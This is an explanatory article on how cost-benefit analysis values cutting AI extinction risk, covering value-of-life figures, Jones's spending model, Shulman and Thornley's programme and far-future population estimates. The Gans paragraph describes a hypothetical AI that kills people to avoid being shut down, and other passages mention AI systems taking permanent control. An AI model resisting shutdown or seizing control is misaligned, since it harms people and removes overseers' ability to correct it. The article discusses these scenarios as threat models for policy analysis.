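# Far-future welfare in cost-benefit analysis of spending to reduce AI risk

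## How does cost-benefit analysis value a lower risk of human extinction?

Cost-benefit analysis is a method of judging a policy by comparing its costs with its benefits, both expressed in money. Governments apply it to road schemes, medicines and pollution rules. Economists and philosophers have also applied it to spending that lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. This spending could fund research on controlling AI systems, tests before release, or regulators. Nobody knows how large the risk is, but *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent put a 5% probability on AI causing human extinction or leaving humanity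 permanently and severely disempowered.

An AI catastrophe that ended humanity would kill everyone alive, about eight billion people, and prevent every life that might have come later. Agencies have decades of practice in valuing the protection of living people but very little in valuing lives that may never begin. There could be so many of those lives that how an analyst values them determines the result. The far-future term is the part of the benefit that comes from people not yet born, most of whom would live in later centuries. It dominates an analysis when it is so large that no reasonable change in the other numbers would alter the verdict. Longtermists, who hold that effects on the long-run future are a key moral priority, often rest their case for reducing extinction risk on this term. Shulman and Thornley object that a government that followed this argument would impose extreme burdens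 on its present citizens for minuscule reductions in risk.

### Willingness to pay and the value of a statistical life

Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk. Survival has no market price, but people often trade money against danger, as when they take a riskier job for higher pay or spend more on a safer car. Economists use these choices to estimate a price for reducing the risk of death.

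Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of death this year, and that each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million. The expected number of deaths, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 10,000 × 1/10,000, or one. The group would therefore pay $10 million to save one life in expectation, and this amount is called the value of a statistical life (VSL). It measures what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk, not the price they would put on their own life or anyone else's.

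The economists Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, give the general formula. Let w be a person's wealth and p the probability of death. Let u(w) be the person's wellbeing if alive, and v(w) the value of the same wealth after the person's death, for instance to heirs. Then

VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p)u′(w) + p v′(w)]

The numerator is the wellbeing lost by dying. The denominator is the wellbeing that one more dollar brings, averaged over survival and death (the prime marks mean "per extra dollar"). Dividing the first by the second converts the loss of wellbeing into dollars. The result is a slope, in dollars per unit of risk, for a person who has a given wealth and faces a given risk.

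American estimates of the value of a statistical life come mostly from people's choices. Researchers compare the pay of dangerous and safe jobs, or the prices of cars with and without airbags. Martin and Pindyck report that most results fall between 3 and 10 times a person's lifetime income or consumption, with an average around 7. Work on airbags and used-car prices gave $9 million to $11 million, while the re-enlistment decisions of US soldiers implied only $3 million to $4 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version in force since March 2026, sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department's figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has increased because prices and real incomes have risen.

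British officials use a "value of a prevented fatality" based on surveys. The transport ministry told Parliament in 2002 that it used £1.14 million in 2000 prices, a number from research into what people would pay for lower risk on the road (Hansard, 2002). TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road* notes that the method has stayed the same since 1997. Current values are in the Department for Transport's *TAG data book*, and a letter to the trade press, TransportXtra's *£2m fatal accident value is not the cost to society*, cites about £2 million for preventing a fatal accident. For health policy, the government values one year of life in full health at £70,000 in 2020/21 prices, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options?* (2025). The American figure for a life is around five times the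 British one. Some of that gap reflects incomes, and some probably reflects method. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the manual for British appraisals, warns that survey answers are often biased or inconsistent and ranks them below evidence from actual choices.

In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the deaths that its rules on fine particles and ozone avoid, as Bloomberg Law reported in *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The agency's stated reason, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), was that money figures implied more certainty than the evidence warranted. That objection would apply much more strongly to estimates of AI risk. HM Treasury argues, however, that leaving a value out of an appraisal amounts to setting it at zero.

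### The survival term

A VSL prices risks to people who exist. Valuing a whole future takes a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's wellbeing into one ranking of outcomes. Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, used a standard one in his Giblin Lecture of May 2026, which is the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026):

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

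Here c_t is consumption at time t, and u(c_t) is the wellbeing it brings. The factor e^(−ρt) shrinks later wellbeing at the discount rate ρ. The survival term S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. The integral adds up the resulting wellbeing from now onwards, and E takes the expected value over the ways the future could go.

In an ordinary disaster, c_t drops and later recovers, while S_t stays at 1. In an extinction, S_t falls to 0 permanently, so every later term in the sum is zero. Suppose that each year of human existence is worth one unit of welfare, that there is no discounting, and that humanity would otherwise last another 1,000 years. A depression that removes 30% of welfare for 20 years causes a loss of 6 units, while extinction causes a loss of 1,000. If humanity would instead have lasted 10,000 years, the loss from the depression is still 6 units, but the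 loss from extinction is 10,000. Unlike the harm of a recoverable disaster, the harm of extinction depends on the future that would otherwise have followed, so assumptions about remote centuries affect present-day budgets.

Leigh's formula measures the wellbeing of a typical person and leaves out the number of people, so a future of ten billion people scores the same as one of ten trillion if consumption per person is the same. Martin and Pindyck multiply wellbeing by the number of people alive at each date, so population size greatly affects the result. An analyst who uses either formula is taking a moral position.

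Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. If humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia, the event was not existential. The two risks can differ greatly. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates they use, puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over a hundred years at about 5%, but the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000. Conversely, if AI systems took permanent control and left people alive but powerless, the death toll might be low while the loss of future potential was nearly complete. A VSL would reflect little of that harm. Leigh groups catastrophes that permanently rule out recovery with extinction. This is reasonable when valuing the far future, but not when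 valuing the harm to people alive at the time.

### The net-benefit formula

All of this fits into one line:

**net benefit = cut in risk × (value to living people + value to future people) − cost**

The cut in risk is measured in percentage points (pp). A policy that lowers the chance of extinction from 2% to 1.9% cuts the risk by 0.1 pp, or 1 in 1,000. The value to living people is roughly their number times the value of a statistical life (VSL). This is the usual government calculation of benefits minus costs, with benefits to people who already exist counted separately from benefits to future people.

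Suppose an imaginary country has one million people and a VSL of $10 million, and its government considers only its own citizens and their descendants. A safety programme would cut the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points and cost $3 billion. Preventing certain extinction would be worth 1 million × $10 million, or $10 trillion, to living people, so the programme is worth one ten-thousandth of that to them, or $1 billion. If only living people count, the programme loses $2 billion. It breaks even if the value to future people is $20 trillion, twice the value to living people. The Green Book calls this break-even point a switching value.

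If an analyst values future people, taken together, at a thousand times as much as living people, the benefit rises to $1,001 billion. Future people then dominate the analysis, because the programme would still pass the cost-benefit test if its cost tripled or if every living citizen were left out of the calculation. It would pass even at a cost of $1 million per inhabitant.

Living people show how much they value safety by what they pay for it, but Leigh points out that future people have no market in which to do the same. The analyst has to derive the value to future people from a social welfare function, then convert it into money by dividing it by the wellbeing that an extra dollar brings today. The economist Jones (2025) does this in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He adds a separate term for the welfare of future generations to the value of a living person's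 remaining life, and sets that term to zero in his main calculation. Giving it any other value involves several choices that the formula does not show.

The value depends partly on how many people will live in the future. Leigh mentions trillions, and also an estimate of a billion billion future people for every person who has ever lived. These figures differ far more than estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) do.

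Another is how good their lives will be. The VSL of roughly $10 million is based on what living people pay to avoid death, so it does not measure the value of a new person coming into existence. Martin and Pindyck note that the function that turns consumption into wellbeing can include a constant that cannot be estimated from people's choices. A larger population raises total welfare if this constant is high and lowers it if the constant is low. Their estimates of willingness to pay are the same in both cases, so those estimates cannot be used to determine the value of additional people.

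The value also depends on how much weight the analyst gives future lives. An analyst may discount them because they come later. On the total view, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains in total, so an analyst who accepts this view will count the absence of good lives as a loss. On a person-affecting view, the fact that a person's life would be good is no reason to create that person, so most of the far-future term disappears.

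Last, the formula multiplies by the reduction in risk. If the value to future people is vast enough, even a reduction of one in a trillion outweighs any ordinary public good, and an analyst has to decide whether to accept that. The probabilities are also unreliable. Leigh invokes Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can state the odds as an insurer would, but he concludes that giving up cost-benefit analysis would be worse than using it with doubtful numbers.

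### From small personal risks to one that everyone shares

The value to living people is the better-founded half of the benefit, but it also has weaknesses. The citizens of the imaginary country could never pay $10 trillion. Martin and Pindyck note that a VSL applied to a whole population can easily exceed the present value of the country's projected output over the next 40 years. With Jones's figures of $10 million for a life and about $85,000 for yearly output per person, the VSL is about 118 years of output per person. This is not a contradiction as long as the VSL is used only as the rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk. Someone who pays $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would not necessarily pay $10 million to avoid certain death.

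There is little evidence on how much people would pay to avoid certain death. Martin and Pindyck cite work by Hugonnier and colleagues, who used health and insurance data on about 8,000 people to estimate both this amount and the value of a statistical life (VSL). They estimated the VSL at about $8.4 million and the payment to avoid certain death at only $447,000. People also cannot pay more than they have or can borrow. Both this limit and the estimate are hard to reconcile with Martin and Pindyck's passing suggestion that people might pay much more than the VSL to avoid certain death.

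Martin and Pindyck's model shows how quickly the slope becomes inaccurate as the risk grows. They consider a disaster that kills a randomly chosen fraction p of the population, so that each person beforehand faces a probability p of death, and calculate the drop in everybody's consumption that would be equally bad. With a VSL of 7 times lifetime consumption and a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 (a common assumption about how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer), that drop is a share 1 − 1/(1 + 7p) of consumption, which is also the most a person would give up to remove the risk.

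| Risk of death removed | VSL × risk, as a share of lifetime consumption | Share that people would give up in Martin and Pindyck's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 35% | 26% |
| 10% | 70% | 41% |
| 100% | 700% | 88% |

Multiplying the value of a statistical life (VSL) by the reduction in the risk of death is nearly right for reductions of a percentage point or less. At 10 points it overstates willingness to pay by more than two-thirds, and for certain death it gives an absurd figure. Martin and Pindyck think the VSL is a fair guide even for pandemics because a severe pandemic, though a calamity for society, gives each person only a small probability of dying. The VSL is also a fair guide for most proposals to reduce AI risk, since they are meant to cut the risk by a fraction of a percentage point or, at most, a point or two.

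Extinction risk also differs from the risks in wage studies and road-safety surveys because those affect one person and leave the rest of the world in place. In the VSL formula, v(w) is the value of a dead person's wealth to others. After an extinction there are no others, so the term drops out, the gap between living and dying widens, and a figure taken from wages is to that extent too low. Another difference tends to make the figure too high. A worker can spread the cost of safety over a lifetime by borrowing from somebody else, but when the whole world pays at once, there is no outside lender. HM Treasury restricts its value of a prevented fatality to small changes in risk and says that it is not for use in emergencies or rescues. No agency has estimated a VSL for a risk that all people share, so applying the figure to extinction is an extrapolation. It seems tolerable for small cuts in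 risk, though errors of a factor of two or three would not be surprising.

Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that a government also cannot judge large projects one at a time, even if it values each one correctly. They measure willingness to pay as the share of consumption that society would give up permanently, starting now, and these shares cannot simply be added together. Society could not spend 110% of its output to avert a list of disasters, even if averting each one looked worth the price.

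Their simplest example has two catastrophes, each of which will halve future consumption unless society averts it. Society would give up 40% of its consumption to avert either one while the other remains a threat, but only 60% to avert both, because each sacrifice leaves people poorer and makes the next one harder to bear. If averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, each project is worthwhile on its own, since 40 is more than 35. But once society has committed to averting one, averting the other is worth only a third of the consumption that remains (20 points out of 60), which is less than 35%, so the best policy is to avert only one.

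For projects that are small relative to the economy, the ordinary rule still holds that a government should carry out any project worth more than it costs. An AI safety budget of a few billion dollars is easily small enough for a large country. A programme that took several per cent of national income would not be, and a government would have to weigh it jointly with spending against pandemics and nuclear war. In Martin and Pindyck's example, catastrophes make people poorer, so leaving one threat unaverted raises the value of averting another, because people who expect to be poor benefit more from any consumption they can save. With extinction, the effect can be the reverse. If an engineered pandemic is likely to end humanity within the century anyway, avoiding an AI catastrophe adds fewer years to humanity's future.

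## How much is AI risk reduction worth if only living people count?

If the value to future people is set to zero, the net benefit depends on the cut in risk, the value of that cut to people alive now, and the cost. Jones uses American figures to calculate how much a country should spend each year to lower AI risk. Shulman and Thornley check whether one programme is worth its price to the United States. Both conclude that the United States should spend much more than it does. That conclusion is better supported for programmes costing a few billion dollars than for the large shares of national income that Jones calculates.

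### Jones's model

In Jones's model, a typical person has an income y and divides it between consumption c and spending x on mitigation, which means anything that lowers the risk. Extinction can happen only once, at the end of a first period of T years, with a probability δ(x) that falls as x rises. If humanity survives, the person goes on to enjoy a remaining lifetime worth V. The person chooses x to maximise

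u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] · β · V, where c + x = y

As in Leigh's formula, u(c) is the wellbeing from consumption. The factor β gives later wellbeing slightly less weight. More spending is worthwhile until the last dollar costs as much wellbeing as it brings, which economists call the first-order condition:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

The left side is the wellbeing a person loses by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in extinction risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life at stake.

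For a rough first estimate, Jones rewrites the condition so that the ratio of mitigation spending to consumption equals the product of three factors. The first is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, which he puts at 0.01 or more. The second is the risk itself, at 1%. The third is the value of a life in years of consumption, which is $10 million divided by $56,000, or about 180. Their product is 1.8%, which could justify spending nearly 2% of gross domestic product (GDP, a country's yearly output).

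A more exact answer requires an assumption about how risk responds to money. Jones uses

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · e^(−αNx)

In this function, δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of it that spending can remove. The rest, (1 − φ)δ₀, remains however much is spent. The removable part declines exponentially with the total spending of all N people, at a rate set by α. Because α is hard to interpret, Jones derives it from ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate.

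Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction, half of which can be removed. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as he told a conference in August 2025. He sets the value of a statistical life (VSL) at $10 million, uses a ten-year period, and discounts future wellbeing by 1% a year. He also reduces V by a quarter, because a 40-year-old with 40 years to live would have only 30 left when the risk arrives.

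The best policy at these values is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a 0.67% chance of extinction. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Change from the baseline | Optimal spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
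| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5 |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3 |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2 |
| Risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9 |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |

Jones then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs. He drew the risk from between 0% and 2%, the removable share from between 0% and 100%, and the other main inputs from similarly wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8%. These percentages depend on his chosen ranges and on treating every value within a range as equally likely, so 65.1% is not the probability that spending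 1% of GDP would be right.

Zero is the best amount when even the first dollar of mitigation costs more wellbeing than it returns. Jones reduces this to an approximate condition:

ξ × T × WTP < 1

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the expected value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. At the baseline, a life is worth about 120 years of consumption after discounting, so WTP is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6. Multiplying by ξ (0.5) and T (10) gives 3, well above 1. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6, below 1, and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

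These detailed figures come from the March 2025 version. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones keeps his main claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, still reports an average slightly above 8% and zero spending in about a third of the simulations.

### A problem with the units

Jones's optimum costs much more than it is worth at his own prices. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It cuts the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. Jones himself says that a person would pay $100,000 to remove the entire 1% risk. (This comparison and the corrected figures below are simple arithmetic on Jones's inputs, and he does not report them.)

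The discrepancy seems to come from the first-order condition. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption, so the cost on the left side is the wellbeing lost by consuming less for one year, but the fall in risk on the right side results from ten years of spending. If all ten years of costs count, the product in the condition for zero spending drops from 3 to 0.3, and optimal spending at the baseline is zero. It is also zero, or very close to it, in every other row of the table.

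AI safety could still be a good use of money. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. If the risk within the decade were 5% and his other baseline values were right, the corrected condition would imply spending about 8% of GDP a year. But the survey question was not limited to ten years, so 5% is a high figure for one decade.

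Jones's risk function also implies that small budgets would achieve very little. With American GDP at about $31 trillion, the first $10 billion would cut the risk by only about 0.0001 percentage points. But in practice the first billions would go to the most promising work, so they could do far more good per dollar than the rest of a $31 trillion programme. If the risk fell steeply at first and then levelled off, a modest budget could pass the test even at a 1% risk.

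A break-even calculation avoids the choice of function. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so if a life is valued at $10 million, the spending is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. Spending $3 trillion could quite possibly achieve this, but Jones gives no evidence that it would. His value for ξ, the effect of spending a year's GDP, is a guess. The economists Growiec and Prettner use a different model in *The Economics of p(doom)* and also find that a typical individual would devote massive resources to lowering extinction risk. In some of their cases, the individual would prefer that nobody develop AI capable of transforming the economy.

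### Shulman and Thornley's programme

Shulman and Thornley do not look for an optimum. They take a list of measures against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and project that the whole list would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 pp. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9. The calculation then takes four steps:

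1. A cut of 0.1 pp in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 pp.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

The $646 billion benefit exceeds the cost by more than half. Some of that benefit would go to Americans born during the decade, but Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who were alive in 2025. That share is worth $517 billion, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test even if nobody else is counted.

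Several of their assumptions are deliberately unfavourable to the spending. The government pays the full cost at the start, and the benefit comes only at the end of the decade. They think a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. With that cut, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. The margin is much thinner if the analyst values years of life instead of whole lives. At $100,000 for a year in full health, they put the benefit at about $412 billion. At $50,000, a threshold often cited in American research, the benefit would be half that and the package as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test, though they believe many of the individual measures would still pass.

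The 0.1 pp reduction is the least well-supported number in the calculation. Using Ord's estimates, Shulman and Thornley put the total risk of global catastrophe from the three sources at about 1.85% a decade, so they assume the programme would remove about one-twentieth of it. In support, they ask the reader to imagine a huge set of possible worlds consistent with present evidence, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000. This explains what a 0.1 pp reduction means but gives no evidence that the programme would achieve it.

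We also learn little about AI spending from this calculation. The listed items cost $319.6 billion before rounding up, of which nearly $300 billion is for pandemic defence and up to $10 billion is for AI safety research and governance. The package could pass a cost-benefit test because of its pandemic measures even if the AI spending achieved nothing, or the AI spending could be the best part of it.

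The AI budget should be tested separately, which Shulman and Thornley do not do, but their figures can be used for it. If cutting the risk by 0.1 pp is worth $646 billion, then spending $10 billion breaks even at a cut of about 0.0015 pp, or roughly 1 in 65,000. If only Americans alive in 2025 count, the figure is 0.0019 pp. Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over a century implies about 1% a decade if the risk is constant, so the programme would have to remove only about one part in 700 of the risk. Even if Ord's estimate were ten times too high, removing one part in 70 would be enough. Someone who thinks that AI poses a real risk, and that research can reduce it, would readily accept that the programme could achieve this. The case for this budget is much stronger than the case for spending several per cent of GDP.

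### Covid-19, asteroids and what the money would buy

Jones offers the Covid-19 pandemic as a check on his results. In 2020 Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the optimal amount. The comparison is also weak because the sacrifice did not remove the risk, since 1.3 million Americans died anyway. The 4% should be compared with the deaths it prevented, which Jones does not estimate.

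In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari adds that people could see whom Covid-19 was killing and knew what the precautions cost, but what an investment to reduce AI risk would consist of is much less clear. He suggests climate change as another comparison; the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on mitigation and prevention. He also doubts that spending on safety can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI, because most proposals to lower the risk would affect that speed.

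Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, objects that a country that prevents extinction shares the benefit with the whole world, whereas a person who stays at home in a pandemic, or a government that buys vaccines for its own citizens, gets most of the benefit. She considers asteroid defence a closer parallel and estimates what the United States has paid for it. On her rough figures, about $3 billion of spending cut the ten-year probability that an asteroid would wipe out the American population by 0.0012 percentage points. That saves around 4,000 lives in expectation, at an implied value of about $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark.

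The low figure could mean that people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or that the public cannot judge whether a government is spending enough on very unlikely events. The second explanation seems more plausible, because in a 2023 survey cited by Chevalier, only 9% of American adults thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Budgets also reflect lobbying and habit, so they are poor evidence of what citizens would pay, though better evidence of what a legislature is likely to approve. By that measure, a legislature is very unlikely to spend even 1% of GDP on AI safety.

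The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper, doubts that spending can reduce the risk much. He argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable economically. If he is right, mitigation would cost society the growth it gives up, which could be far more than a research budget. Jones's model leaves this cost out, because income in the model does not depend on safety spending. But Gans overstates his case when he calls slowing down the only method. Shulman and Thornley list research on making powerful systems do what people intend and on understanding how neural networks work, neither of which requires a slowdown. Nobody knows how much this research lowers the risk, so it is too early to conclude that it has no effect.

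Gans also questions the danger itself. He considers a scenario in which an AI system kills people to stop them from shutting it down, and argues that people have no reason to threaten a system so valuable to them, so the system has no reason to attack. This argument addresses only one route to catastrophe. Jones's examples include a criminal who uses AI to design a virus, and a system could also do enormous harm in pursuing some goal even if nobody threatened it. Gans himself considers misuse by malicious people a significant risk that deserves more attention.

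### Countries that act alone

A cut in extinction risk protects everyone, but a national cost-benefit analysis usually counts only the country's own citizens. The benefit is therefore proportional to the country's population and VSL, while the cost of the programme stays the same. Britain's population and VSL are each about a fifth of the current American figures, so the same cut in risk is worth about one twenty-fifth as much in a British analysis. The difference is smaller in Shulman and Thornley's main calculation, which uses a low American VSL, but their package would still be worth only about $50 billion to Britain, an eighth of its cost. The $10 billion AI programme would have to cut the risk by about 0.02 pp to break even for Britain alone, compared with 0.0015 pp for the United States.

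Jones's model has the same implication, though he does not discuss it. If a country with a tenth of America's GDP spends the same share of its income on mitigation as the United States, it buys only a tenth as much. The baseline product of 3 in his condition for zero spending shrinks in proportion to the size of the economy, so a country with less than about a third of American GDP should spend nothing if it acts alone. China is the only other country above that threshold. These figures use the condition as Jones wrote it, and correcting its units would raise the threshold.

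Countries could solve this problem by sharing the cost. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious figures but worthwhile for a group of countries. Chevalier is less hopeful, because countries outside the group would get the same protection without paying. If the United States restrained its own AI industry, poorer countries might also develop AI faster and so increase the danger. Her figures on asteroid defence support the worry about free-riding, since Europe and the United States pay for nearly all of it.

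### Other uses of the money

A programme that passes a cost-benefit test is better than not spending the money, but another programme might do more good at the same cost. In September 2026 the economist Justin Wolfers presented Jones's framework to general readers in his newsletter, Platypus Economics, using airbags as his first example. Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags and avoid about 5,000 deaths, which comes to $1.2 million per life saved. Since the government values a life at about $10 million, airbags are a bargain. Wolfers concludes that the United States should spend much more on AI safety. He also discloses that Jones is a friend, now on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic, an AI company, and that Jones wrote the two papers before moving there.

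Charities can save lives much more cheaply than airbags do. A comment under the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) notes that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life in poor countries for about $5,000. That is 1/2,000 of the VSL in Jones's model. A donor who cares equally about everyone alive would consider this option, even though a government that values only its own citizens would ignore it.

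The table shows how much a $10 billion AI safety programme would need to cut risk to meet each of these standards. The figures are calculated from the numbers above. The second and fourth rows assume that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, and they leave out discounting.

| Standard | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|
| Break even for the United States, on Shulman and Thornley's figures | 0.0015 pp |
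| Save American lives as cheaply as airbags | 0.0025 pp |
| Break even for Britain alone | 0.02 pp |
| Save lives worldwide as cheaply as GiveWell's charities | 0.025 pp |

To match the best charities, the programme would have to be about 16 times as effective as it needs to be to pass the American cost-benefit test. Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited money, have made rough estimates of whether it could. In one set of estimates, which excludes future people, saving a life costs $375 through work on AI risk, $1,000 through work on pandemics and $1,250 through work on nuclear war, compared with $4,500 through global health charities. An equivalent benefit costs $450 through work on animal welfare. The AI figure assumes that $100 million a year for 30 years would remove one hundredth of a 10% risk.

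These differences are small given that the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred, so the causes look roughly equal in cost-effectiveness. The estimates also apply to early spending, and the next tens of billions of dollars would probably achieve much less per dollar. On Jones's baseline assumptions, spending a year of American GDP on AI risk would save lives worldwide at about $1.5 million each, some 4,000 times the effective altruists' figure. The two estimates are for budgets of very different sizes, but most of the gap comes from different guesses about how effective the spending would be. Someone who cares only about people alive today has good reason to support some AI safety work, but no clear reason to put it ahead of every other cause.

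Current spending on safety is small by any of these standards. Jones's minimum of 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and he told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", though he didn't say how much is being spent. Shulman and Thornley mention one of the few public figures, $20 million in safety research grants from the US National Science Foundation. Their own proposal would cost about $1 billion a year. According to Chevalier, Congress and the President cut spending on AI risk in the 2026 budgets but maintained it for asteroid defence. Lashkari put investment in AI itself at about 1% of American GDP in 2025, so to meet Jones's minimum, the country would have had to spend about as much on AI safety as it was investing in AI.

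## What happens when future people are added to the sum?

Counting future people can raise the value of a cut in extinction risk by a factor of thousands or of trillions, depending on how many the analyst expects. Early cost-benefit work on extinction made little use of them. The American judge Richard Posner applied the method to asteroid strikes, scientific accidents and other threats to humanity in *Catastrophe* (2004; reviewed in Parson's *The Big One*, 2007). One of his examples was a particle collider that critics feared might destroy the Earth. The Harvard Crimson reports that Posner supposed, for the sake of argument, a 1-in-10-million chance of this over ten years. With six billion people alive, that comes to 600 expected deaths, or 60 a year. If another 100 trillion people would otherwise have lived, which is a low figure in this literature, the expected loss rises to ten million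 lives, or a million a year.

Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, a figure that Mises Daily ridicules in a review. That is $100,000 for each person then alive, so future people can have added very little to it. The figure also conflicts with his estimate, reported by Reason, that a bioterrorist attack killing 100 million Americans would cost $1 quadrillion, made up of $7 million per death and $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The deaths of 100 million people cannot cost more than the deaths of everyone, so the $600 trillion makes sense only as a very cautious minimum.

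*How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (RealClearScience, 2020) values every present and future life at $50,000, which is 1/200 of the usual American value of a statistical life (VSL). It still puts the loss from extinction at $150 quintillion, which implies about three quadrillion lives. At that value, an annual risk of only 1 in 200,000 of a catastrophic asteroid strike would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year on prevention, more than nine times the world economy. RealClearScience calls the amount preposterous, but a lower value per life would not help much, because the result comes from the number of lives.

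*Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) treats the value of preventing extinction as the value of all future human lives and estimates what asteroid defence would cost per year of life saved. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports that estimate as about $2.50. At the $100,000 that Shulman and Thornley use for a year in full health, asteroid defence would be worth 40,000 times its cost. Matheny also made a case for spending that did not rely on future people. RealClearScience quotes him as saying that ordinary VSLs would warrant $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity were going to die out within a generation.

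Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate that protection against bioweapons costs between ten cents and tens of dollars per life-year if future lives count. They do not conclude that health budgets should all go to preventing extinction. Ordinary health spending probably lowers the risk too, and some of it is very cost-effective. Eradicating smallpox, for example, cost less than $300 million and probably saved millions of lives.

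### Why the population estimates are so large

The largest estimates assume that people, or conscious machines, will settle space. *Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the best-known early estimate. It starts from the roughly 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If each star supported ten billion people, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people at a time. Computers could support far more minds. Bostrom assumes that a civilisation could draw enough power from one star to run 10^42 operations per second, and that a human mind needs 10^17. That gives 10^25 minds per star, or 10^38 in the supercluster. He treats this as the number of lives lost for every century that settlement is delayed.

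Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more to a utilitarian than developing technology quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay we could cause would last years or decades. Lowering the chance of a billion-year future by one percentage point is as bad as losing 1% of the billion years, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile for a cut of one millionth of a percentage point. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he argues more generally that even relatively small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value on many theories of value.

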